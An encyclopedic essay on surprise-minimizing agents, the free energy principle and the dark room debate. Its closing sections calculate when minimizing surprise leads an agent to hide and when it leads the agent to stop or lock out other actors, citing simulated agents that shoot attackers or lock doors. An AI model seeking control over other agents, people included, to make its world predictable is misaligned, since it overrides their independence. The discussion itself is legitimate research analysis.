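# Surprise-minimizing agents and control-seeking behavior

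## Surprise, predictability and homeostasis

A surprise-minimizing agent is a software agent or robot that learns or evolves to make its observations more predictable. The idea comes from theoretical neuroscience, where Karl Friston proposed that living things persist by avoiding states that are improbable for their kind. Machine-learning researchers later turned this proposal into a training signal. One objection, known as the dark room problem, is that an agent that only minimizes surprise should stay in an unchanging room forever. Some simulated agents do become inactive, but others play Tetris competently, keep their balance when struck, or shoot enemies that disturb them.

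### Surprise and entropy

Surprise, or surprisal, here measures how improbable an event was under a model, and does not refer to a feeling. If the model gave the event probability p, the event's surprise is −log₂ p bits. An event of probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, an event of probability 1/16 carries 4 bits, and an event of probability 1 carries none. Because of the logarithm, the surprises of independent events add. Any particular sequence of four fair coin tosses has probability 1/16, and its 4 bits are the sum of 1 bit from each toss.

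Surprise depends on the probability a model assigns to an event, so the same event can be surprising under one model and not under another. A train that passes at 3:07 every night has very little surprise under a model that includes the timetable.

Entropy is average surprise, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs. It measures how spread out the outcomes are. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the examples of a fair coin, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with ten equally likely values, which has about 3.32 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because tails is very surprising (3.3 bits) but rare.

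An inaccurate model increases average surprise. Suppose a coin has two heads but the model gives heads a probability of 1/2. The tosses have zero entropy, yet the average surprise is one bit per toss. In general, the average surprise under a model cannot fall below the entropy of the events themselves. An agent can reduce it by improving its model or by behaving in ways that make the events more regular.

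### Rewards for surprise and rewards against it

Most of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze or the current picture on a screen, and takes an action that leads to a new state and yields a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and one run from start to finish is an episode. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The policy also determines how often the agent visits each state, a distribution called its state visitation. The entropy of this distribution is close to zero if the agent stands still and high if it wanders everywhere.

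The procedure does not specify where the reward comes from. Designers often write it by hand, as a game score or a point for reaching a goal. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that this does not scale, because someone has to design a good reward for every new environment. The alternative is an intrinsic reward, which the program computes from the agent's own experience without an external task score.

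Intrinsic rewards mostly push agents toward the unfamiliar. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 of them and sorts them into families under the headings of curiosity, entropy and competency. Curiosity rewards favor prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy rewards favor states that the agent has rarely visited, and competency rewards favor outcomes that the agent can reliably produce and tell apart. Surprise minimization fits none of these descriptions because it rewards familiar states. It is a minority approach, and it is interesting largely because it reverses the usual one.

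The usual approach, rewarding agents for surprise, works better than one might expect. Burda's group trained agents in 54 environments with the surprise of each new observation as their only reward, and gave them no score and no signal that a game had ended. The best variant scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, losing the last life restores the wall of bricks to its starting pattern. The agent has seen that pattern many times and can predict it, so it earns little reward there and learns to stay alive. Since seeking surprise can also lead an agent to stay alive, self-preservation in a game doesn't show that the agent minimizes surprise.

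The approach is vulnerable to noise, because a truly random event remains surprising however long the model trains. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The movement doesn't affect the agent, but the prediction error never fades, so the agent keeps getting rewarded for watching. The standard example is a television showing static, which gives the "noisy TV" problem its name. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly, though some got there after long enough training. An earlier fix measured prediction error only on features of the scene that the agent's actions affect. It fails in this case because the agent's own action produces the noise, as Mavor-Parker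 and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured this failure on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 pixels, and in the other half, each cell shows a new random pattern at every visit. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error ended up wholly in the random half within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps, because patterns it could not learn to predict kept producing reward. Its model of the learnable half finished with an average error of 7.11, against 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. When Bhaskara and Wang subtracted from the reward an estimate of the error that training cannot remove, the average error fell to 1.86. They tested only one small grid, and moving at random does well there because it has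 no walls.

A better learner would have the same problem. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyzed the optimal policies for such rewards, regardless of whether training would find them. In their example, a machine's alarm either sounds once, at a time the agent cannot know in advance, or never sounds. The agent's first action commits it to one of two modes. In inspection mode, it immediately learns whether the alarm will ever sound, but the display then stays dark. In play mode, the display keeps showing digits and colors that follow a known random rule, so the agent learns nothing from them. Whatever the discount factor, every policy that maximizes discounted surprise chooses play mode.

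Reversing the sign makes the reward log p, so the agent is rewarded most for reaching states to which its model already assigned high probability. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng et al., 2019) introduced a learning algorithm of the same name that uses this reward. The algorithm fits a model to the states the agent has visited so far in the episode and rewards the agent for visiting similar ones. Average surprise under the model is never less than the entropy of the states, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on that entropy. The method is intended for unstable environments, which become more disordered unless the agent acts to prevent it.

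This reward has its own failure in stable environments. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces two small worlds designed to bring out both failures: a still maze with one exit, and a field of butterflies that fly at random until caught. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports results for several methods on 10 by 10 versions. In the maze, the SMiRL agent's success rate averaged 0.01 at its best point in training, while two curiosity methods reached 1.00. Among the butterflies, SMiRL averaged 2.7 catches per episode, a random walker 2.3 and one of the curiosity methods 1.7. But the other curiosity method caught 3.3, so the two kinds of reward have only roughly opposite strengths.

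### Homeostasis and the set point

Homeostasis means keeping a variable close to a set point despite disturbances. A household thermostat set to 20°C, for example, might switch the heater on when the room falls below 19.5°C and off when it rises above 20.5°C. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer. The thermostat needs to measure only the temperature to correct for this. The human body keeps its temperature around 37°C in a similar way, by shivering and sweating.

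Surprise is defined relative to a probability model of where a variable ought to be. For body temperature, the model could be a bell curve centered on 37°C with a standard deviation of half a degree. The surprise of a reading is then a constant plus a term that grows with the square of its distance from 37°C. A reading of 38°C carries about 2.9 bits more surprise than one of 37°C, and a reading of 40°C carries about 26 bits more. As long as the curve stays fixed, minimizing surprise is equivalent to keeping body temperature at the set point.

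The equivalence breaks down if the agent learns its model from its own recent history. If the heating in a house fails and the temperature stays at 5°C for a month, a thermostat set to 20°C registers an error of 15 degrees. A program that has spent the month fitting its model to the readings predicts 5°C, so a sudden return to 20°C would produce high surprise. "Keeping things steady" can therefore mean holding a value that somebody chose or holding whatever value the agent's model has adapted to, and the two aims can require opposite actions.

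### The free energy principle

Friston's free energy principle treats homeostasis as the avoidance of surprise. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, 2018) starts from the observation that a living thing keeps returning to a small set of its possible states. Its temperature, chemistry and daily routines stay within bounds. Because it is likely to be in only a few states, the probability distribution over its states has low entropy. Entropy is also the long-run average of surprise, provided that the share of time spent in a state matches the state's probability, an assumption that Friston (2013) makes explicit in *Life as we know it*. A creature that stays alive must therefore, on average, avoid states that are surprising for its kind.

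A creature cannot compute the surprise of what it senses, because that would require summing over every hidden cause that might have produced the sensation. It can instead compute free energy from its model and its current beliefs. Free energy equals the surprise plus a penalty for the gap between those beliefs and the correct ones. The penalty is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise.

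Suppose a mouse hears a rustle that, in its model, has two possible causes. The wind blows three quarters of the time and then makes a rustle with probability 1/6. The rest of the time a cat is nearby and makes a rustle with probability 1/2. Each cause contributes 1/8, so the rustle has probability 1/4 and a surprise of 2 bits. The free energy is the surprise of cause and rustle together, averaged over the mouse's beliefs about the cause, minus the entropy of those beliefs. The surprise of cause and rustle together is 3 bits for either cause. If the mouse believes wind and cat are equally likely, which is correct given the rustle, its beliefs have an entropy of 1 bit and the free energy is 2 bits, the same as the surprise. If it is certain of the wind, its beliefs have no entropy and the free energy is 3 bits. Free energy is unnecessary with two causes, because the surprise can be computed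 directly, but a real field has too many possible causes to sum over.

The overconfident mouse can lower its free energy from 3 bits to 2 by revising its beliefs, but no further, because the surprise itself is 2 bits. To reduce free energy further, the mouse has to act, for instance by moving somewhere with fewer rustles. Active inference explains behavior through this second step, in which an agent acts to make its predictions come true.

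In the 2013 paper, Friston argues that any system that lasts, and has the right kind of statistical boundary between inside and outside, will *appear* to minimize free energy. An observer can describe a cell this way, but the description does not determine which actions the cell will take. Friston also concedes that the older argument, that anything that fails to minimize free energy cannot exist, was somewhat tautological. An engineer who rewards a learning program for low surprise is doing something more specific, and the results may depend on details the free energy principle does not cover, such as where the model comes from.

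### Three responses to disturbance

A thermostat with wheels and an arm, in a room where the window keeps blowing open, could keep its reading steady in three ways. It could avoid the change by rolling into a cupboard away from the draft. It could counteract the change by running the heater for as long as the draft lasts. Or it could remove the source by shutting the window, and locking it if a person keeps opening it. The tasks that Berseth and colleagues built include something like each of these: a room that pursuing enemies cannot enter, a simulated humanoid that must stay upright while objects hit it, and a shooting game in which the agent can fire at its attackers. A reward for low surprise depends only on the resulting states, so if all three methods leave the readings equally regular, they earn the same reward.

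The last response matters most for other agents. Control-seeking behavior means acting to reduce what the surroundings, including other agents, can do on their own. The central question is whether, and under what conditions, an aim of keeping things steady leads an agent to seek such control. An agent might shoot its attackers because having fewer independent actors around generally makes its surroundings more predictable. It might equally do so because the game offered nowhere to hide, in which case the behavior reflects the design of the game more than the aim. The two explanations predict different behavior when the agent can hide, or when the disturbance is too weak to be worth removing.

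## The dark room argument and the replies to it

Critics of the free energy principle have long argued that an agent that minimizes surprise would find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the argument as a conversation in which the information theorist Chris Thornton presses the objection, Friston answers it, and the philosopher Andy Clark takes a position between theirs. All three see some truth in the idea that living things reduce surprise, but they disagree about how much it explains.

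### Thornton's dilemma

Thornton's objection comes down to five steps:

1. An agent acts only to reduce its surprise.
2. The surprise of a sensation depends on the probability that the agent gives it.
3. An agent with no prior interpretation of the world can take its probabilities only from the frequencies of its own sensations.
4. Measured by those frequencies, surprise is lowest where the sensations never change.
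5. Such an agent should therefore block out its senses, or go to the nearest dark room and never move again.

Animals do neither, so at least one of the first three steps must be wrong. Sims (2017) adds in *The Problems with Prediction* that an animal that went to a dark room and stayed there would find no food or mate, so natural selection would soon eliminate such animals.

The obvious step to give up is the third, since animals plainly do interpret what they sense. Thornton thinks this creates a new difficulty. Suppose someone turns up for a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch. Deciding that this is an athletics meeting makes the scene unsurprising. But it was only surprising to someone who already had football in mind, so the wish to reduce surprise can't also explain where the right interpretation comes from. And if an agent may have any interpretation,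 then every behavior reduces surprise under some interpretation, and the principle is true by definition. Thornton's dilemma is that the principle predicts very stupid behavior if agents have no interpretations and predicts nothing if they can have any.

Thornton illustrates the free choice of probability model with four imaginary camera robots at a football ground. All four minimize surprise, and a blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of each one's picture. MIN1 assumes that colors come from light falling on solid objects. Pink is unlikely in a stadium, so the robot moves about to get a sharper view of the blob and crashes into a barrier. MIN2 expects pictures to consist of blobs and does nothing. MIN3 expects texture everywhere, wanders off, and ends up in a back room looking at a tartan flag. MIN4 understands football roughly as people do. It recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch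 and flees. The example is a joke, but it is a fair warning to anyone who trains a program on a reward for low surprise, because the robots' behavior depended entirely on their probability models.

### Surprise under a model

Friston rejects step 3. He argues that every agent starts with a model of the world, because its body, sense organs and wiring already embody expectations about its environment. He cites the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, which holds that anything that regulates a system well has to model it. This requires distinguishing H(s), the entropy of the sensations themselves, from H(s|m), their average surprise under the agent's model m. A dark room brings H(s) close to zero, but it does the same for H(s|m) only if the model expects darkness.

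Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 1/64 at any moment and splits the rest equally among eight daylight scenes, about 1/8 each. The creature's surprise is 6 bits at every moment in a dark room and about 3 bits in a meadow where the eight scenes turn up equally often. The room has an entropy of 0 bits and the meadow has 3, so an agent that minimizes H(s) picks the room, while this creature, which minimizes H(s|m), picks the meadow.

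Suppose a different creature's model gives darkness probability 1/2 and each daylight scene 1/16. It registers 1 bit of surprise in the dark and 4 bits in the meadow, so it stays in the dark. Friston points out that such creatures exist, since some animals have evolved to live in caves. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) call the dark room problem a misapprehension about the word "surprise". They write that most animals would find a dark room surprising because they would be starving in it.

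Friston's version of the claim is that dark-room agents can exist only if some creature can survive indefinitely in dark rooms. He admits that this is a deliberate tautology and compares it to natural selection, where animals are here because they are fit and are fit because they are here. When Clark presses him, he says that only the part about surprise is a truism. Free energy adds something, he argues, because a creature that cannot compute its surprise must use this bound on it instead, which requires inferring what is causing its sensations. That would explain why animals perceive at all. Thornton still does not see how a particular way of bounding surprise could bear on whether reducing surprise makes a creature live longer.

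Clark himself worries about how much the principle leaves unsettled. Friston claims that each environment has a single best model, the one with the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a robot designer would select it. Clark replies that many species share a woodland, each adapted in its own way, and that it is unclear which of them would count as "best". The camera robots raise a similar difficulty. As Thornton describes it, MIN2 registers very little surprise, so it ought to do well by Friston's criterion, but it would film badly. Clark answers that selection would favor robots that film properly. That seems right, but the requirement to film properly then comes from outside, and it determines which surprise the robot minimizes.

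Friston's distinction refutes step 3 only if the creature cannot revise its model too freely. A creature that kept refitting its model to whatever it sensed would reduce its average surprise to the entropy of its sensations, which is 3 bits in the meadow and zero in the dark room. Clark described the same possibility in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, a 2015 post on The Brains Blog, where an agent sits in a quiet corner and its simple predictions of darkness, silence and no food all come true. In the 2012 dialogue, Friston says that an agent's prior beliefs do get updated, though evolution sets some of them over a much longer time than learning takes. Schwartenbeck and colleagues are more explicit. In their scheme, the beliefs that represent goals are fixed, so no sensation can change them.

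Hunger is the usual test case for the dark room argument. The natural reply is that anyone in the room would soon want to eat. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes an answer from the philosopher Colin Klein. Lying in the dark, he could accurately predict that his hunger would get worse until he died. Predicting hunger is different from being moved by it, so hunger can drive an agent out of the room only if the agent keeps predicting a full stomach despite all the evidence.

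Sims asks how an expectation could resist evidence like that. If the brain merely represents the body's needs as beliefs, it is not obvious why it shouldn't revise them. Sims suggests that the expectation may be built into the body. Cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesize by day and fix nitrogen at night, and their internal chemical clock keeps a cycle of roughly 24 hours even when there is no light to set it. One can describe the clock as an expectation of daylight that persists through a long stay in the dark. But nearly any stable feature of an organism then counts as a prediction, and Sims concedes that the free energy principle may lose its empirical content this way. Klein had called the principle a "Galilean idealisation", meaning that, like the frictionless plane in physics, it is strictly false but possibly useful. This doesn't much worry Sims, since physicists get a lot of use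 out of idealized laws.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, trace the paradox to the old belief that an agent needs an accurate model of the world. In a commentary of the same year, *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, they describe the model as a compact record of useful links between action and sensation, together with the outcomes the agent seeks. If the model predicts rewarding states, acting to fulfill its predictions produces sensible behavior. This is probably the clearest way to think about the problem, and it means that the goals are in the model from the start and minimizing surprise only leads the agent to pursue them.

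### Expected free energy

Another reply is that an agent minimizing surprise over the long run may do well to accept some surprise now, because what it learns will make later events easier to predict. On this view, a curious agent leaves the dark room even if it finds the dark comfortable.

To plan this way, an agent has to score actions by what they are likely to bring. The score in active inference is the expected free energy, G, and lower is better. The literature contains several versions. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, split it into an instrumental part, which concerns goals, and an epistemic part, which concerns information. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, divide the information into two kinds. Information about the *state* concerns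 how things stand at the moment, and information about the *parameters* concerns how things work in general. Whether there is milk in this cup of tea is a question about the state. What milky tea tastes like is a question about the parameters. For a policy π, measured in bits, the whole score is

G(π) = E[−log₂ P\*(o)] − E[D(Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s))] − E[D(Q(θ|s,o) ‖ Q(θ))]

E[ ] is an average over what the agent thinks will happen if it follows the policy. P\*(o) is the preferred distribution, which gives high probability to the observations o that the agent aims for, so the first term is the expected surprise of its observations relative to its preferences. Q stands for the agent's beliefs, s for the hidden state and θ for the parameters. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. In the second and third terms, it measures how much the agent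 expects an observation to change its beliefs. These two terms are subtracted, so expected information gain lowers the score.

Imagine an animal in a dark den. Outside, the ground is wet if it has rained and dry if it hasn't. There is also an unfamiliar kind of bush that either always has berries or never does. The animal considers all four combinations equally likely. Its preferred distribution gives 1/4 to darkness and 1/8 to each of the four daylight scenes, so it prefers darkness to any single scene outside. The remaining 1/4 goes to observations it wouldn't make whether it stayed or left.

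If the agent stays, it is certain to observe darkness, which has a surprise of 2 bits under its preferences, and it learns nothing. If it goes out, it observes one of four scenes, each with a surprise of 3 bits. But it learns from the ground whether it has rained (1 bit about the state) and from the bush about that kind of bush (1 bit about the parameters). The table gives the totals and shows what happens on later days.

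| Choice | Surprise against preferences | State information | Parameter information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the den | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Go out, weather and bush unknown | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go out, bush already known | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Go out, weather and bush both known | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

On the first day the animal leaves, because 1 is less than 2. On the second day it already knows about the bush, so the two choices are tied. If it can hear the rain from inside the den, it would learn nothing more by going out, and it stays in. Curiosity gets this animal out of the dark room once. It will keep leaving only if the world keeps producing things worth finding out or its preferred distribution favors daylight. If the animal gave darkness a probability of 1/64, as the meadow creature did, the penalty for staying would be 6 bits, and it would leave however well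 it knew the neighborhood.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues found the same fading curiosity in their 2019 simulations. Their agent, which they compare to a rat in a T-shaped maze, chose between an arm with a small certain reward and an arm with a larger reward at unknown odds. It favored the unknown arm at first because visits there taught it about the odds. An agent already certain that the odds are even would learn nothing more about them from another visit. For the same reason, expected free energy assigns no information value to watching static on a television if the agent already knows the static is random.

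In an earlier formula, from the 2013 paper by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, the agent tries to match the outcomes it expects to the outcomes it prefers. When expanded, the formula gives the value of a policy as the entropy of its outcomes plus their expected utility, where utility is the logarithm of the preferred probability. For the animal in the den, this gives 0 − 2 = −2 for staying and 2 − 3 = −1 for leaving, so leaving again ranks higher. It's odd that entropy counts as a benefit here, since the free energy principle starts from living things keeping the entropy of their states low. The two are compatible because the preferred distribution is narrow for things like body temperature, where large variation would be fatal, and can be broad for things like scenery.

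That makes the choice of preferred distribution very important, and Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that researchers have given hardly any attention to how to specify it. They gave four agents the same navigation task on a grid and varied only the preferences. Agents whose preferences included intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how their environment worked.

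Constant, Friston and Clark (2024) write in *Cultivating creativity* that a predictive agent can escape the dark room only if it comes equipped with the belief that it should, namely that its actions will reduce its uncertainty. Their simulated forager looks for rewards on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. At every step, they attach an outcome it strongly dislikes to the cell it occupies, so that it will not stay put. This is a sensible choice for a simulation about creativity, but it means that the agent keeps moving because its designers gave it an aversion to staying still.

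### The exchange of 2020

Sun and Firestone, two psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, revived the objection in May 2020. They aimed it at predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its input and works to reduce its prediction errors. The most ambitious versions are supposed to explain everything the mind does.

Sun and Firestone largely accepted Friston's explanation of why people leave dark rooms. If people predict that they do not linger in them, then lingering produces error and leaving reduces it. But they worried that the same reasoning could explain too much. It could also say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. They compared this with B. F. Skinner's claim that reinforcement explains all behavior. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that children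 talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that the children reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that an explanation that fits anything explains nothing. Sun and Firestone argued that explanations based on self-prediction are likewise either false or trivially true.

They also raised a puzzle about when an agent would act rather than revise its prediction. A thirsty person who predicts a drink of water can remove the prediction error by drinking, but revising the prediction would also remove it and might be easier. Perhaps "I drink when I'm thirsty" is a prediction that evidence can't revise. But people on a religious fast or a hunger strike do go without, apparently by revising it. One could add exceptions for unsafe water, fasts and strikes, but with enough exceptions the prediction would only describe what people do.

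*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) replied that because actions change the future, an agent that has to minimize its error over time must also reduce its uncertainty about the world. It will therefore look for information even if its error rises for a while. The paper argued that this was more than relabeling, since the information terms come out of the mathematics and models built on them make testable predictions, for instance about eye movements. It conceded that the approach might not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. It did not count this as a failure, because it treated the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses and held that frameworks are not themselves tested.

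Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, defended the fixed expectations instead. They argued that an agent's predictions about itself must be biased toward good outcomes, or it would never act to bring them about. The body keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine, and that expectation drives the animal to forage. How strongly a prediction resists revision depends on its precision, the confidence the system places in it. In a hunger striker, an ideological expectation temporarily has more precision than the signals from the stomach. A child who expects to be a math whiz but isn't one will eventually lower the expectation, and what worked as a goal becomes an ordinary belief. They also claimed that the theory is highly testable, because once one specifies an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term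 error.

That last claim is fair, within limits, but accepting it means accepting most of Thornton's objection. The theory makes definite predictions once someone has specified the expectations. Thornton's complaint was that the predictions depend on those expectations and the principle doesn't determine them.

Klein wrote a reply on different grounds, meant as a letter to the same journal, but found it too compact for one and archived it instead. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, asked how a brain that passes only error signals upward could act in time. Suppose someone opens the front door and sees an elephant. If the error signal is a single bit, right or wrong, the brain must try its guesses one by one, which is too slow when the animal is an approaching lion. If the signal is rich enough to specify the elephant, the brain could have sent that information upward without making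 a prediction first. Klein grants that the trade-off sometimes favors error signals, as in the control of movement. The argument is more about brains than dark rooms, but it shows that a formula may fit the behavior without describing the mechanism behind it.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, replied to the two published letters. They imagined adding to the dark room a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat to keep the temperature comfortable, and whatever else the body needs. If homeostasis determines what people expect, this "Homeostatic Room" should be ideal, yet it seems unlikely that anyone would stay. The optimistic predictions could be extended to cover friends and hikes, but what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. An ascetic's optimistic forecast is a day of solitary meditation. Predictive processing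 was supposed to do without desires, but this extension reintroduces them as a list of favorable predictions.

They also gave a counterexample. Someone who expects to drink too much on an evening out may take less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If predictions drove action in the way the theory requires, this prediction should make the person drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, should help make it happen. Similarly, expecting a stock-market crash does not lead people to cause one. Van de Cruys and colleagues might answer that such a forecast lacks the precision needed to drive action. But then precision has to track the difference between what people expect and what they want, which is the distinction the theory was meant to eliminate.

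Sun and Firestone asked how long the long run was, since Seth and colleagues hadn't specified it. A day, a lifetime and the history of a species would all give different predictions. A terminally ill patient who finally takes a dream trip has little time left to use the information gained from it.

The dispute has not moved very far since. Lundh (2026), in a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, discusses the version of the argument in the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2024 book, *Living on Earth*. Godfrey-Smith writes that an animal that really wanted to smooth the flow of experience would stay in a dark room, and that this dead end shows there is more to life than reducing surprise. Lundh thinks the criticism fails for the reasons Friston gave in 2012, that surprise is relative to a model and that human models contain a preference for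 light. But Lundh adds that this makes it necessary to understand the models in much more detail, and is reluctant to credit bacteria with beliefs about which states are likely. Lundh regards preferences as prescriptions that cannot be reduced to descriptions, and Sun and Firestone would presumably agree.

### People in monotonous rooms

Psychologists have tried something close to the Homeostatic Room. In *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment*, Bexton, Heron and Scott (1954) paid 22 male students $20 a day, more than double what they could normally earn, to lie on a comfortable bed around the clock, getting up only to eat and use the toilet. Each student wore a translucent visor that let in light but no patterns, and gloves and cardboard cuffs that limited touch. Although the students were fed, warm and well paid, the experimenters found it difficult to keep them for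 more than two or three days.

Much shorter periods are enough to make people uncomfortable. In *Just Think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) left people alone for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think, and most did not enjoy it much. In one study, the room also held a button that delivered an electric shock. The participants had tried the shock beforehand, and 42 of them had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. During 15 minutes alone, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women in this group pressed the button at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

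These results count heavily against the claim that people seek the least varied sensations available. They also count against a narrow version of Friston's reply, in which the only expectations that matter concern needs such as food and warmth, because Bexton's students had those needs met. A broader version is consistent with the results. Sims suggests that eyes that evolved to respond to changing light might register the absence of change as surprising, in which case a student wearing a translucent visor would be in a highly surprising state.

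The shocks are harder to explain by curiosity about the world, because the participants already knew what the shock felt like, and it's difficult to see what anyone could learn from the hundredth. An expectation of stimulation would explain them, but so would a dislike of boredom that has nothing to do with prediction. Neither experiment can separate the two explanations, because neither measured what the participants' brains predicted. An experiment that could separate them would need a way to find out people's expectations other than by watching their behavior.

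This obstacle disappears with artificial agents, since the designer can read the model directly from the program. But the experiments on people don't carry over to these agents. A program has no inherited preference for daylight or conversation, and if its model comes entirely from its own recent experience, Thornton's step 3 may describe it rather well. Some simulated agents did hide when they had the chance.

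### Leaving the room or changing it

The argument and the replies are mostly about when an agent will stay in the dark, and much less about what it does otherwise. Lundh quotes Friston's remark that the first thing anyone would do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights, because that resolves uncertainty. This is a good answer to the objection, and the person in it changes the room instead of leaving. A creature that expects light can go out into the daylight or switch on a lamp. If someone else keeps switching the lamp off, it can argue with them or lock them out.

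Expected free energy ranks these options only by the observations and information the agent expects from each. Locking the other person out will often score well on the preference term, since the light then stays on. The information terms may count against this for a while, because the agent can learn from a person whose behavior is still hard to predict. In the den, that kind of benefit disappeared once the animal knew the bush. Which option ranks first depends on the preferred distribution, how far ahead the agent plans, and what its surroundings let it do.

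## When minimizing surprise favors hiding and when it favors control

Suppose an object occupies one of four cells and at every step jumps to a random cell, possibly the one it is already in. An agent that knows this rule assigns each cell a probability of 1/4, so every sighting of the object gives the agent 2 bits of surprise. An episode lasts 20 steps, and only the object counts toward surprise, not the agent's own position. The agent can watch the object, hide from it or stop it.

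If the agent watches the object, it accumulates 40 bits of surprise. Hiding produces the least surprise, 2 bits, because the agent sees the object only once on its way into a room, then closes the door and faces a blank wall, which it predicts perfectly. Stopping the object produces 6 bits, because the agent needs three steps to reach and freeze it, and the object jumps on each one. After that, the agent knows where the object is and registers no surprise.

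This calculation measures the surprise of the agent's observations. A reward could instead depend on the state of the whole world, which includes the object whether or not the agent can see it. The object keeps jumping behind the closed door, and each jump adds 2 bits, so hiding now produces 40 bits of surprise, as much as watching. Stopping the object still produces only 6, which makes it by far the best option. The two cases differ only in what the designer feeds into the reward.

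This choice doesn't arise in the mathematics of SMiRL, because Berseth and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes two natural ways to extend the method to an agent that sees only part of the world. The designer can treat the observation as the state, which favors hiding in this example, or have the agent estimate the hidden state and compute surprise from the estimate, which favors stopping the object.

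### Closed rooms and leaky ones

If there is no room and the agent can see all four cells wherever it stands, observations and world states are equally surprising. Watching the object produces 40 bits of surprise under either measure and stopping it produces 6, so the agent stops it.

Even without a quiet room to retreat to, an agent can hide from surprise if it can turn away from the source. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) trained a SMiRL agent on grids of rooms, some with flashing lights. The agent avoided surprise by staying in the empty rooms or turning to face a wall.

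The hiding place must also be quiet for hiding to keep surprise low. Suppose the object bangs on the door at unpredictable times, on average once in 25 steps. Each step behind the door then carries about 0.24 bits of surprise on average, most of it from the rare bangs. Over the 19 steps in the room this adds 4.6 bits, which brings the total for hiding to 6.6 bits. That is slightly more than the total for stopping the object, so stopping it becomes the best response.

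A leak adds surprise at every step, while stopping the object adds it only once. If the room lets in 0.01 bits per step, stopping the object becomes the better choice after about 400 steps. So for an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present, any leak, however small, eventually makes control better than hiding. I would not read too much into this, since control has other drawbacks for real agents, and they might be able to repair the door. In the experiments by Fickinger and colleagues, a second policy took turns controlling the same body and was rewarded for surprising the first. It learned to take the agent back to the noisy room, and the first policy responded by locking the door.

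### Predictable movement

The jumping object is unpredictable and visits many cells, but an object can also visit many cells in a predictable order. Suppose a different object moves in a fixed cycle, from cell 1 to 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. After one sighting, an agent that knows the cycle can predict every later position, even though the object spends a quarter of its time in each cell.

Three measures of surprise treat this object differently:

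- **Next-step prediction** is the surprise of each observation given everything the agent has seen before.
- **Observations visited** is the entropy of all the observations in an episode, regardless of their order.
- **World states visited** is the entropy of all the states the world passes through, regardless of order and of whether the agent sees them.

The last two are averages per step, so the table multiplies them by 20 to make the totals comparable. It assumes that the randomly jumping object spends equal time in each cell if left alone, and that the agent sees either object in three different cells before freezing it in the third.

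| Measure | Object | Watch | Hide | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step prediction | Random | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Next-step prediction | Cycling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Observations visited | Either | 40 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| World states visited | Either | 40 | 40 | 11.4 |

Stopping scores 11.4 bits in the lower rows, compared with 6 in the first, because the measures in those rows ignore order. The object spends 18 of the 20 steps in its final cell and one step in each of two others. That distribution has an entropy of 0.57 bits per step, which doesn't reflect that the two steps in other cells came at the beginning. Hiding rises from 2 bits to 5.7 for the same reason.

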